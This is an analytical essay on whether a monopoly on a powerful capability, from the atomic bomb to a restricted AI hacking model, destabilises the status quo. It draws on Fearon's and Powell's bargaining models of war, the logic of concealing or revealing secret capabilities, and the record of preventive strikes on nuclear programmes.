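# Does restricting a powerful capability to a few holders destabilise the status quo?

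## What does it mean for a few to hold a capability that others lack?

Sole possession of a capability, or a monopoly, means that one state, company or faction, or a few acting together, can do something important that their rivals cannot. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. A smaller case arose in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with advanced hacking ability, and let only selected institutions and companies use it. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, treats that decision as an early sign that AI may split into two tiers, one for everybody and one for approved users. Some people think such a concentration threatens the existing order by inviting coercion, seizures of power and wars, while others think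 it keeps the peace and that spreading the capability would cause harm.

Theodore Hall tried to prevent an American monopoly on the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one. In October 1944 he was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States was secretly designing the weapon. He used his leave in New York to find a Soviet intelligence contact, and he continued passing material through couriers in 1945. The material included the principle of implosion, the method for setting off a plutonium bomb. His reports helped the Soviet programme, though historians differ on how much time they saved it. American codebreakers had his name by 1950, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the mid-1990s.

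In a written statement that became public on 14 September 1997, Hall explained that during 1944 he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. According to The Independent's *Obituary* (1999), he reasoned that another slump might bring a fascist government to power in the United States, and that this government might use the bomb to dominate the world. He had watched economic collapse do something similar in Europe. In an account that Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* reproduces, his wife Joan recalled him telling her in 1947 that he had feared the country "might become a very reactionary power after the war" and dictate to everyone else. In a 1997 memorandum he wrote that this danger "probably wouldn't happen anyhow", but he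 thought he could make it even less likely at small risk to himself. Steve James, who made a documentary about the couple, told WEMU in *Steve James on his new film about a Manhattan Project scientist* (2023) that Hall worried sole American possession would be "destabilizing".

Hall gave this explanation half a century after the fact, and the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, is suspicious of it because the balance of power was easier to cite in 1997 than in 1944. Weinstein (1997), in *BOMBSHELL*, a review of the book for which Hall wrote his statement, contrasts the statement with a report in the KGB's files by Sergei Kurnakov, the Soviet agent who met Hall in New York. Kurnakov reported that he asked Hall why he was giving away American secrets, and that Hall replied that the Soviet Union was the only country one could trust with such a thing.

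That reply expresses a preference about who should have the bomb, not an objection to monopoly. But in the longer extract that Spartacus Educational prints, Hall added that since nobody could take the weapon away from the other countries, the Soviet Union should know about it, so that it would not come to the peace conference as "a blackmailed power". If Kurnakov reported him accurately, Hall was already worried about leverage in 1944, though he also had a faith in the Soviet state that he later admitted was mistaken. The difference between these motives matters because a more trustworthy holder could reassure someone who distrusts only the present one, but not someone who objects to monopoly itself.

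### The claim, step by step

Stripped of its history, Hall's fear is an instance of a general argument:

1. Someone acquires a capability that changes who would win a contest.
2. Only that party, or a few acting together, has it.
3. They can therefore demand more than they could before, or simply take it.
4. Those on the outside foresee this, fear it and react.

Smirnov and Zubok recount in *Nuclear Weapons after Stalin's Death* that Stalin told his scientists to end the American nuclear monopoly. The monopoly counts as destabilising only if American demands or the reaction of those without the bomb made the use of force more likely, and the Soviet decision to build a bomb is not enough to establish that.

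Some evidence instead suggests that a monopoly can restrain a rival. Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, a history of Soviet espionage in America, argue that Stalin grew bolder in his diplomacy because he knew his spies would soon help him break the American atomic monopoly. If they are right, the monopoly had been restraining him, and Hall helped to remove that restraint. This is an inference about one man's state of mind. It also partly confirms the general argument, since a leader relieved that a monopoly will soon end must have felt pressure from it, though such pressure can produce caution as easily as conflict.

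A person can also fear a monopoly without accepting Hall's remedy. Writing in 1994 about the views of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, the Federation of American Scientists listed three beliefs a person would need to condone sharing the secret: that nuclear weapons in several hands would end war by making it impossible to win, that international control of the weapons was desirable but out of reach, and that the United States was liable to act aggressively while its window of opportunity lasted. Without any one of these beliefs, the case is a good deal weaker. The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal* reports that Bohr and the physicist Joseph Rotblat shared Hall's worry about an American monopoly. Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, and Rotblat resigned from it.

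### Terms

A *capability* is the power to do something that matters in a contest, such as destroying a city, breaking into computers or automating research. It requires more than knowledge. Wellerstein points out that most of the work in making a nuclear weapon is producing the uranium or plutonium. A state with a perfect blueprint but neither material does not yet have the capability.

The *holder* is whoever can decide how the capability is used, whether a state, a company, an agency or a small group inside one. Hall's scenario depends on this definition, because an election or a coup could change the holder while the bombs stayed in the same bunkers and belonged to the same state.

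*Sole possession* means that one holder, or a few acting together, has a capability that rivals lack. It differs from *restricted access*, in which a holder lets selected users employ the capability but keeps control of it. For example, the companies that Anthropic admitted to Mythos could use the model, but Anthropic still decided who had access. Those companies were better off than firms without access, though they were not holders. Tanabe expects gaps in capability and competitiveness between users with access and users without it. A holder can still restrict access after losing sole possession, if a rival has built an equivalent and restricts that too.

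*Matching* means acquiring a capability equivalent to a rival's, whether by one's own work, imitation, theft or purchase. The *lead time* is how long this takes after the first side has the capability. Many apparent attempts to keep a permanent monopoly are really attempts to lengthen the lead time. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Wellerstein says the better-informed American generals, such as Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, knew that other countries' scientists could study nature too. They thought secrecy would make catching up harder and slower, and that the delay was worthwhile.

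*Wide release* means making a capability available to nearly anyone, as Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has urged for AI models. It differs from matching, though people often treat the two as the same cure for monopoly. Hall, for example, gave the implosion principle to one government rather than to a newspaper. An argument for a second holder may not support wide release, because two governments can watch and threaten each other in ways that a crowd of strangers cannot.

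The *status quo* is the existing division of power and benefits, among states or between rulers and ruled. To *destabilise* it is to make it more likely that someone will change it by force or start a war to prevent such a change. A holder that never intends to attack can therefore destabilise the status quo if its neighbours expect an attack and strike first.

### What is left when everyone has it

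A capability may have *positional value*, which exists only because others lack it. A poker player who can see the other hands has a great advantage, but loses it if all the players can see all the hands. *Absolute value* is the value that remains when everyone has the capability. A vaccine, for example, protects the person who takes it whether or not their neighbours take it too.

Let A be what a capability is worth to its only holder, and E what it is worth to that holder once everyone has it. The capability's absolute value is E, and its positional value is A − E. E is zero for the card-reader, while A and E are about equal for the vaccinated person, as long as the vaccinated are not at war with the unvaccinated.

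Most capabilities that governments care about combine an advantage over those who lack them (A) with an effect that remains when everyone has them (E). People who agree about A may disagree sharply about E, which is negative if everyone would be better off with nobody having the capability. Bohr hoped that the bomb would make war unwinnable, which amounts to believing that E was positive, since each state would be safer from invasion in a world of several nuclear powers. Someone who expects accidents, or a reckless ruler with a bomb, may put E well below zero and still agree that being the only nuclear power was worth a great deal.

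Positional value also gives a holder a selfish reason to restrict a capability. If nearly all of the capability's value is absolute, the holder loses little by sharing it, and rivals who go without are worse off but not especially threatened. The holder may still have other reasons to restrict it, such as safety. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason applies, because a holder who fears misuse and one who wants an advantage would both restrict access.

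### Three contests

The argument depends on who the rivals are. In the familiar case, they are states. States have no court or police force above them, so each must consider what the others could do. But a large state that falls behind can often catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

Citizens usually cannot match their government's capabilities, such as an air force. Laws and elections protect them, as does the fact that rulers have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. A capability that reduced this need could shift power from citizens to their government, even if every foreign government had it too.

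In a contest between a company and a state, the company may have a capability that the state lacks, but the company's own government can tax it, regulate it or seize its computers. Other governments have much less power over it, and Tanabe advises them to secure access to advanced models through diplomacy and to consider AI strategies of their own. When they do, their contest with the foreign company starts to resemble a contest with the country it operates from.

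Restoring the balance in one of these contests can leave another unchanged. In Hall's scenario, fascists would first take power inside the United States, and the United States would then dominate the world. A Soviet bomb might have deterred a fascist America from attacking abroad, but it would have done nothing for the Americans living under that government.

### Overturning the status quo, or defending it

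The holder of a monopoly can use it to change the status quo or to preserve it. Hall imagined a government that would use the bomb to remake the world. A government content with its borders and influence could use the same bomb to stop others from changing theirs by force. At home, a ruling party that alone could read every message might uncover a planned coup and so preserve the constitution, or it might use the messages to ruin the opposition and never leave office. Which effect the capability has depends on what the holder wants, how much it already has, and what the people outside believe about it.

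Stability is different from justice, since a dictatorship that nobody can remove may be very stable. One can object to living at a holder's mercy even if the holder behaves well and no violence ever follows. That is an objection to domination, and it would still apply if monopoly were proven to keep the peace. Calling a restriction "destabilising" is a narrower claim, that it makes force more likely, and this has to be argued for each holder and each contest.

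Every version of the argument faces two objections. A single holder so strong that nobody dares to challenge it may keep the peace better than several equally strong rivals. Releasing the capability widely may also arm people whom no threat of retaliation can deter.

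## How does sole possession become bargaining power, and what is left once rivals catch up?

Theodore Hall feared that a country with the only atomic bombs could dictate to everyone else. How much it could get depends on what would happen if the others refused and it had to fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon sets out a simple model of this, starting from the fact that both sides lose something in a war. Both would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. In the model, a threat is worth what the side making it would get by fighting, and the losses both sides would avoid leave room for a deal.

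### The bargaining range

Suppose, in a variation on Fearon's own illustration, that two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. They can divide it, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes everything. Fighting costs each side 10. At even odds, each side can expect 50 minus its costs, or 40, from a war. Neither will settle for less than it could get by fighting, so A must receive at least 40 and at most 60. Any division between those limits leaves both better off than a war would. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

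If A gains a capability that B lacks and its chance of winning rises to 80%, A can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and B can expect 20 − 10 = 10. The range moves to between 70 and 90. Even without using the capability, A will now accept no less than 70, which is more than the 60 that B would previously have conceded at most. If B then matches the capability, the odds become even again and the range returns to 40 to 60.

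If A would win a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer a deal to war when A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, whatever the value of p, so sole possession moves the range without narrowing it. As long as both sides know the odds, a strong favourite and an underdog have as much room for a peaceful deal as two equals.

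Fearon also considers what happens if A can simply take a share and leave B to decide whether to fight over it. A does best to take 90, the most it can take without B choosing to fight. B gives way, but the threat of force has changed the status quo.

Whether a monopoly gives A a reason to make demands depends on what A had before. If the two sides were sharing the prize equally, neither could gain by fighting at even odds. The monopoly gives A a reason to demand more, because it could now expect 70 from a war and has only 50. But suppose A already had 75, perhaps from an earlier war. At even odds, B would have a reason to attack, since it could expect 40 and has only 25. If A had a monopoly, neither side would have a reason to fight, because B could expect only 10 from a war and A only 70. If B then matched A's capability, the odds would be even again and B would once more have a reason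 to attack.

### What matching leaves

If the two sides always settle in the middle of the range, A gets 50 at first, 80 while it has the monopoly and 50 again once B catches up. A's gain comes entirely from having a capability that B lacks, because the capability in this example affects only who would win. A weapon may also affect how much a war would hurt, and that effect remains after a rival acquires the same weapon.

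In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separates the strength to take or hold something from the power to hurt. "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," he writes. How much strength is enough depends on how much the opponent has. Two sides cannot both overpower each other, but they may well be able to devastate each other.

Suppose that A's new capability leaves the odds of victory even but raises B's losses in a war from 10 to 40. B can then expect only 10 from fighting, so it would concede as much as 90 to avoid war. If B matches the capability, A's losses rise to 40 as well.

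| Situation | A's chance of winning | Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | A's share in a peaceful deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the capability | 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 |
| Only A has one that helps it win | 80% | 10 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| Both have one that helps them win | 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 |
| Only A has one that hurts B | 50% | 10 | 40 | 40 to 90 |
| Both have one that hurts the other | 50% | 40 | 40 | 10 to 90 |

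Once both sides have the power to hurt, war is worse for each of them, so the range of divisions they both prefer to fighting is wider than the original 40 to 60. That leaves more to bargain over, and each side may be tempted to find out how much the other will concede to avoid disaster. The odds of winning are little help in predicting where in that range they will settle.

### When striking first pays

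So far it has made no difference who attacks. Suppose now that both sides have the capability, that war costs each of them 10 again, and that whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Each side can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from striking first, so each will hold back only if it already has at least 60. Together they would need 120, but there is only 100 to share, so no division satisfies both.

Each side would still do better with an equal split than with a war in which both attacked at once, which would be worth 40 to each. But neither can trust the other to keep to the split. This is a commitment problem: both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but the bargain fails because at least one of them would have a reason to break it. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without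 a sheriff, they have no way to enforce a truce. They also cannot rely on the threat of later punishment, because the first betrayal may kill the victim.

If war costs each side 30 instead, peaceful divisions exist again. Striking first brings 70 − 30 = 40, so neither side gains by attacking if A has between 40 and 60. At a cost of 20 each, only an equal split works. Fearon's general condition is that no peaceful division can hold if a side's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the example, the difference between those chances is 70 − 30 = 40 points, which is more than combined costs of 20 but less than combined costs of 60.

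A rival that matches the capability can therefore eliminate the range of peaceful settlements that existed under a monopoly. With costs of 10 each and no benefit from surprise, A's 80% advantage left a range of 70 to 90. Two equal holders with a large first-strike advantage have no such range. Whether a second holder makes war less likely depends on the benefit of surprise and the costs of war, as well as the number of holders.

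Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but he finds no sign that they thought one side would prefer attacking to any possible settlement. They had already been living in peace while holding the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other problems more dangerous by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept. If the first to strike won 55% of the time and war cost 10, each side could expect 45 from attacking first, so A's share would have to lie between 45 and 55. War would then be more likely if the prize were hard to divide or a bluff went wrong.

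Not every offensive weapon favours whoever strikes first. Some reduce the losses from attacking without making success more likely, which narrows the bargaining range but does not give either side a reason to strike first. Others make total victory and total defeat both more likely. Fearon argues that these could widen the range, because governments that care most about survival would be more afraid of fighting.

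Even a mistaken belief in a first-strike advantage can be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports Fearon's argument that countermeasures could thwart AI-enabled first strikes, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. The paper adds that unjustified fears of such a strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that wrongly put its chances at 70% would expect the same 60 from attacking as one whose estimate was correct.

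### What a holder needs before it can bargain

A monopoly on a capability gives its holder leverage only if the capability is usable and the threat to use it is credible. The target must also know about the capability, and revealing it must not destroy it.

A holder that keeps a weapon secret may not be able to use it well. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, an assessment of research on secret weapons, warns that a weapon kept so secret that nobody practises with it under realistic conditions may perform badly when needed, or not work at all. Secrecy can also leave a holder's own commanders uninformed. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, quote an American wargamer who called secret capabilities in classified exercises "magic pixie dust". Players learn nothing about how these capabilities work and have to trust that they do.

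A threat to fight is credible only if fighting would leave the holder better off than it already is. When only A can hurt B, as in the fourth row of the table, B would concede up to 90 to avoid a war. But if A has 50 and threatens to attack unless it gets 80, B has good reason to think A is bluffing, because a war is worth only 40 to A. A would do better to seize the extra 30 and leave B to decide whether to start a war over it. The power to hurt may therefore be worth much more to a side that can act first and then defend what it took than to one that needs the victim's cooperation.

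Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, so credibility also depends on the stakes. The losses a government would accept to keep a province might be many times what it could gain from winning a fishing dispute. A very destructive weapon may therefore be useless for extracting small concessions.

Schelling adds that the victim has to understand what the holder wants and believe that giving in will prevent the harm, because certain death "gives him no choice". A sole holder may find it hard to give this assurance, since a rival that yields today may be weaker when the next demand comes.

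The victim's ignorance can be just as great an obstacle to a deal. Suppose A secretly acquires the capability that raises its chance of winning to 80%, while B still believes the odds are even. B will concede at most 60, because it thinks it could get 40 by fighting. A will accept no less than 70. They can't reach a deal, although they could settle anywhere from 70 to 90 if both knew the true odds.

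If A tries to close the gap by showing B its capability, and B can then neutralise it, the odds become even again and A can hope for a deal worth at most 60. A expects 70 from a surprise attack, so it does better to keep the capability secret and fight. In this example, either an open monopoly or equality would allow peace, but a secret monopoly that would not survive disclosure leads to war.

In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, when Japan's leaders decided to fight, their chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if they attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far their own untested army had improved. They had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, and most historians think they would have preferred a deal. But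 the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

### Conceal or reveal

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. They illustrate the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but has not yet told anyone. The machine guarantees retaliation, but it can't deter an attack because other countries don't know it exists. The film's Soviet Union could have announced it safely, since the machine would still have worked. Many real capabilities can't be announced safely because publicity could stop them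 from working.

During the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet ballistic missile submarines very successfully. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets about the tracking, and Green and Long write that the United States took years to recover some of the ability it lost. If the Americans had tried to use this advantage to frighten Moscow, they might have lost it sooner. They could have claimed to know where the submarines were without explaining how, but an adversary has good reason to treat such an unproven claim as a trick.

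Green and Long suggest that whether a state conceals or reveals a capability depends on how easily it could replace the capability and how easily its rival could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The programme would have been valuable in a war, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so the Americans had strong reasons to conceal it.

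The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet communications that showed Moscow was lying about what had happened. The release revealed something about American eavesdropping to the Soviets, but the method was not unique. Changing Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and Green and Long think the air defence forces would probably have resisted a major overhaul.

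Earlier scholarship mostly held that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that this view is too strong for long peacetime competitions. A state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if the capability can be duplicated and it is uncertain whether the rival can respond. Holmes agrees that the political gains from revealing one may be worth some military risk, because allies and enemies watch who looks likely to win.

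Sometimes a holder can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that it had effective stealth aircraft, and apparently also fed them false technical details, though much of the evidence for the deception comes from one of its organisers. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence that the Soviets had developed a way to counter stealth. The United States may therefore have kept both the deterrent and the military advantage, at least for a while.

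A state can usually advertise its nuclear weapons without making them useless, but it usually has to choose between advertising a software flaw and keeping it usable. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Lindsay and Gartzke conclude that offensive hacking operations are "better used than threatened", while the reverse is true of nuclear weapons. They worry that if one nuclear power can secretly interfere with another's command systems, the two may have very different ideas of who would win, and each may expect the other to back down.

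### Signalling and shaping

A capability that makes a poor threat can still be very valuable to its only holder. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who wrote *The Hacker and the State* and later advised the White House on AI, distinguishes signalling from shaping. Signalling means trying to change what an opponent chooses to do, for example by threatening it, while shaping means improving one's own position directly. In an interview with Kuo (2020), he compared signalling to changing how the other side plays its hand at poker, and shaping to "stacking the deck or stealing cards". He thinks hacking is very bad for signalling, because it often needs secrecy and victims find it hard to interpret, but excellent for shaping. Examples of shaping include espionage, sabotage and secretly weakening encryption.

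Shaping works without the victim's knowledge or agreement, so a holder can benefit without meeting most of the conditions for leverage. In the worked example, A could use secret access to B's networks to steal war plans, improving its odds without making a demand. The gain might appear only later, in a negotiation that went unexpectedly well or a war that B unexpectedly lost. B has no demand to resist, which lowers the risk of an immediate crisis. But B will keep bargaining as if the odds were even, which is how the secret monopoly led to war.

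Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, discussed the company's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He said such a model might have "some brandishing value" because it adds to the status of the country that has it, but a government that wanted to attack others would keep it quiet so that nobody went looking for the flaws the model had found. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, said in the same discussion that if only the attacker has such a tool and the defender does not know, it is "pretty open season".

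Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that models like Mythos will let their holders coerce others, much as nuclear weapons let states coerce opponents they would once have had to defeat in battle. He expects this power to reach nearly anyone once others match the model, so he predicts widespread blackmail rather than leverage for a single holder. One of his examples is the 2021 ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline. Ransomware gangs avoid the problem of disclosure by attacking first and bargaining afterwards. By the time the victim learns of the weakness, its files are locked, and it is paying to end a harm rather than to prevent one.

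States might also be able to make threats with software flaws they have not yet used. Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, propose that a state could privately tell its target about a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and attach a demand. The target can repair that flaw but now has reason to think the challenger has others at least as damaging. Giving up a valuable flaw also shows that the challenger is serious. The plan works only if the state has a large stock of flaws, and disclosing one may help the target find more. Neuman and Poznansky accept that the threat would suit only modest demands, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

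A model like Mythos could greatly reduce what a holder gives up by using this tactic. According to Krishnan, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and fewer than 1% of them had patches by mid-April 2026. Buchanan's argument is most convincing when flaws are scarce and each disclosure uses up something valuable. A holder that can find new flaws faster than its victims can fix them loses little by revealing a few. It would still have to make a demand small enough that the victim would rather meet it than refuse, and persuade the victim that the attacks would then stop.

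A first holder that has quietly exploited its lead keeps the plans and designs it has already copied, even after rivals catch up. A defender with an equivalent model can search its own software for the flaws the first holder has been using and repair them, which closes off future access. The defender can also start stealing secrets itself, but that does not make the copied material secret again.

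## Why might rivals attack before the holder's lead is complete?

A government that is still building a capability will be stronger next year than it is now. Rivals that expect this may attack now rather than wait and bargain from a weaker position. A war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war. Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the fear of a surprise first strike. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

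To prevent such a war, the side growing stronger would have to promise not to use its new strength to demand more later, but nobody can enforce that promise. This is a commitment problem, like the one facing Fearon's gunslingers. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows how it can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims.

### A worked example

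Suppose A and B share a prize that yields 1 a year indefinitely, and both value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's. The whole prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If they fight, the winner keeps everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. At even odds, B can expect 10/2 − 1 = 4 from fighting now.

A is about to acquire a capability that will reduce B's odds of winning to 20% from next year onwards. Fighting would then bring B only 2 − 1 = 1, so A will offer B just enough to prevent a fight, which is a tenth of the prize each year. The most A can offer B today to keep the peace is this year's whole prize. B's best peaceful outcome is therefore 1 today plus 0.9 of the 1 it can expect next year, or 1.9. B can get 4 by fighting now, so it attacks.

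A smaller decline may not lead to war. If B's odds will fall only to 45%, fighting next year would bring 3.5, and the best peaceful outcome is 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so B waits. A high cost of war can also prevent an attack. If A's capability would leave B with no chance of winning, B's best peaceful outcome would be this year's prize of 1, because it could expect nothing from next year onwards. B would still have no reason to attack if war cost it 4 or more, because fighting now would bring at most 5 − 4 = 1.

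| B's odds next year | Cost of war to B | Value of fighting now | Best peaceful outcome | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Waits |
| 43% | 1 | 4 | 3.97 | Attacks |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 1.9 | Attacks |
| 0% | 1 | 4 | 1 | Attacks |
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 1 | Has no reason to attack |

In Fearon's general version, A's chance of winning rises from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>, a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff this year, and war reduces B's payoff by c. If B could still gain something by fighting later, it attacks now when δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)². In the example where B's chance of winning falls to 20%, the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks.

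An equal split every year would be worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 each can expect from a war. But next year A could get 8 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep to an equal split. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. B can have this fear without thinking that A is unusually greedy or will ever attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage.

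### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a war settles the matter for good. If the loser could rebuild and resume its project, B would gain less from winning and have less reason to attack.

It also assumes that A, once stronger, will concede only what it must. In Powell's analysis, A can be more generous, up to the point where it would do better by fighting. Since A could get 7 from a war next year, it can credibly promise B at most the remaining 3. Peace would then give B at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is still less than 4, so even a generous A cannot prevent the war. If war cost A 2 instead of 1, A could credibly promise B as much as 4 next year. Peace could then give B up to 4.6, but B would have to rely on A's generosity.

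How quickly A's lead grows can matter more than how large it becomes. Suppose B's odds still fall from 50% to 20%, but by five percentage points a year over six years. B then gains little by fighting in any one year rather than waiting for the next, and A can make up the difference out of that year's prize. A would have to give B 85% of the prize in the first year, falling to 60% in the sixth, and could then cut B's share to 10%. The same shift that caused a war when it happened in one year now happens peacefully. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

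He also works out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war of a given destructiveness. In a version of the model where states are very patient and the declining side makes the offers, a war that would destroy 20% of the prize breaks out only if the odds of winning will shift by more than 25 percentage points. If the war would destroy half the prize, no shift is large enough to cause it.

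A rising state can sometimes remove the motive for war by giving up some of what makes it stronger. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack it. But giving an opponent territory such as the Golan Heights can make that opponent stronger in the next dispute. A state might make one such concession if it could be sure the opponent would not use it to extract more.

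Fearon doesn't think the preventive motive is usually enough to cause a war by itself. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it support the Slavs in the Balkans more aggressively and so endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria-Hungary could not have held it to that promise once Russia was stronger. The Germans nevertheless seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. In Fearon's view, their fear of decline made them much readier to risk a war, and misjudgements about who would fight then led to one.

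### When nobody is sure what the rival is building

The worked example assumes that A grows stronger without choosing to, but a government usually has to decide to build a capability, and it may decide not to if its rival would notice and attack. A can expect 4 from a war and 5 from an equal split, so it would do better not to build the capability. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace prevails when such investments are perfectly visible, because the threat of preventive war deters them.

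B may attack on suspicion if A might be able to finish the capability in secret. Suppose B doesn't know whether A has a project that will cut B's odds to 20% next year. If there is no project, B can count on at least 4 next year, because the odds will still be even. B's best peaceful outcome is then 4.6 minus 2.7 times the probability that the project exists. Fighting brings 4, so B attacks if it puts that probability above about 22%. B could therefore attack even when A has no project, if A cannot prove it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that Iraq had already given up.

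Better information would prevent some of these wars, but it can also remove any hope of a settlement. Powell discusses Britain in the 1930s. As the British grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, it became clearer that satisfying him would take more than they were willing to concede.

B might try to destroy the project without fighting a full war. The capability would reduce what B can get next year from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, which is worth 2.7 today. If B were certain that the project existed and that a strike would destroy it, striking would be worth 2.7, minus whatever B would lose from the strike and any retaliation. If the project is only 50% likely to exist, and the strike only 50% likely to work, the expected benefit falls to a quarter of 2.7, or about 0.68. B would then hold back if it expected to lose 1 by striking. A strike that only delayed the project would be worth even less.

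Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a related case, the spread of a new military technology, in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). They find that when neither side has the technology yet, war is more likely if one is well ahead in the race to get it. The side that is behind may therefore attack to prevent a monopoly. When one side already has the technology, they find that war is more likely if its rival's acquisition would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. In that case, the holder may attack to keep its monopoly.

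### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the best test of these ideas, because a bomb can suddenly shift the balance between two states and takes years to build. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that attacks and serious plans were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers.

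In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the analysis behind the result for earlier violent conflict with the original data and code and got the same estimate to three decimal places, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a register of repeated studies. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether different choices about what to count would change the result.

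Attacks on nuclear facilities have been rare, with 16 between 1942 and 2007, most during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two in peacetime, both by Israel. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. Both countries had already fought Israel more than once. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, by which time Israel and Iran had exchanged direct missile strikes.

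States have planned many more preventive attacks than they have carried out. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, recounts that President Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. During the 1994 crisis over North Korea's programme, American officials were "prepared to risk a war to stop it", as the defence secretary William Perry later put it, but a diplomatic agreement made that unnecessary.

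Some of these decisions seem to contradict the finding that retaliation and condemnation don't deter attacks. The United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The findings may differ from these cases because the 2010 dataset includes plans that leaders seriously considered and then dropped. Fear of retaliation could stop a government from launching a raid even if it didn't stop the government from planning one.

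The statistics also cannot measure how many programmes the fear of attack prevented. If Debs and Monteiro are right that visible threats deter governments from starting programmes, some of the most successful threats are missing from the data because no programme ever began.
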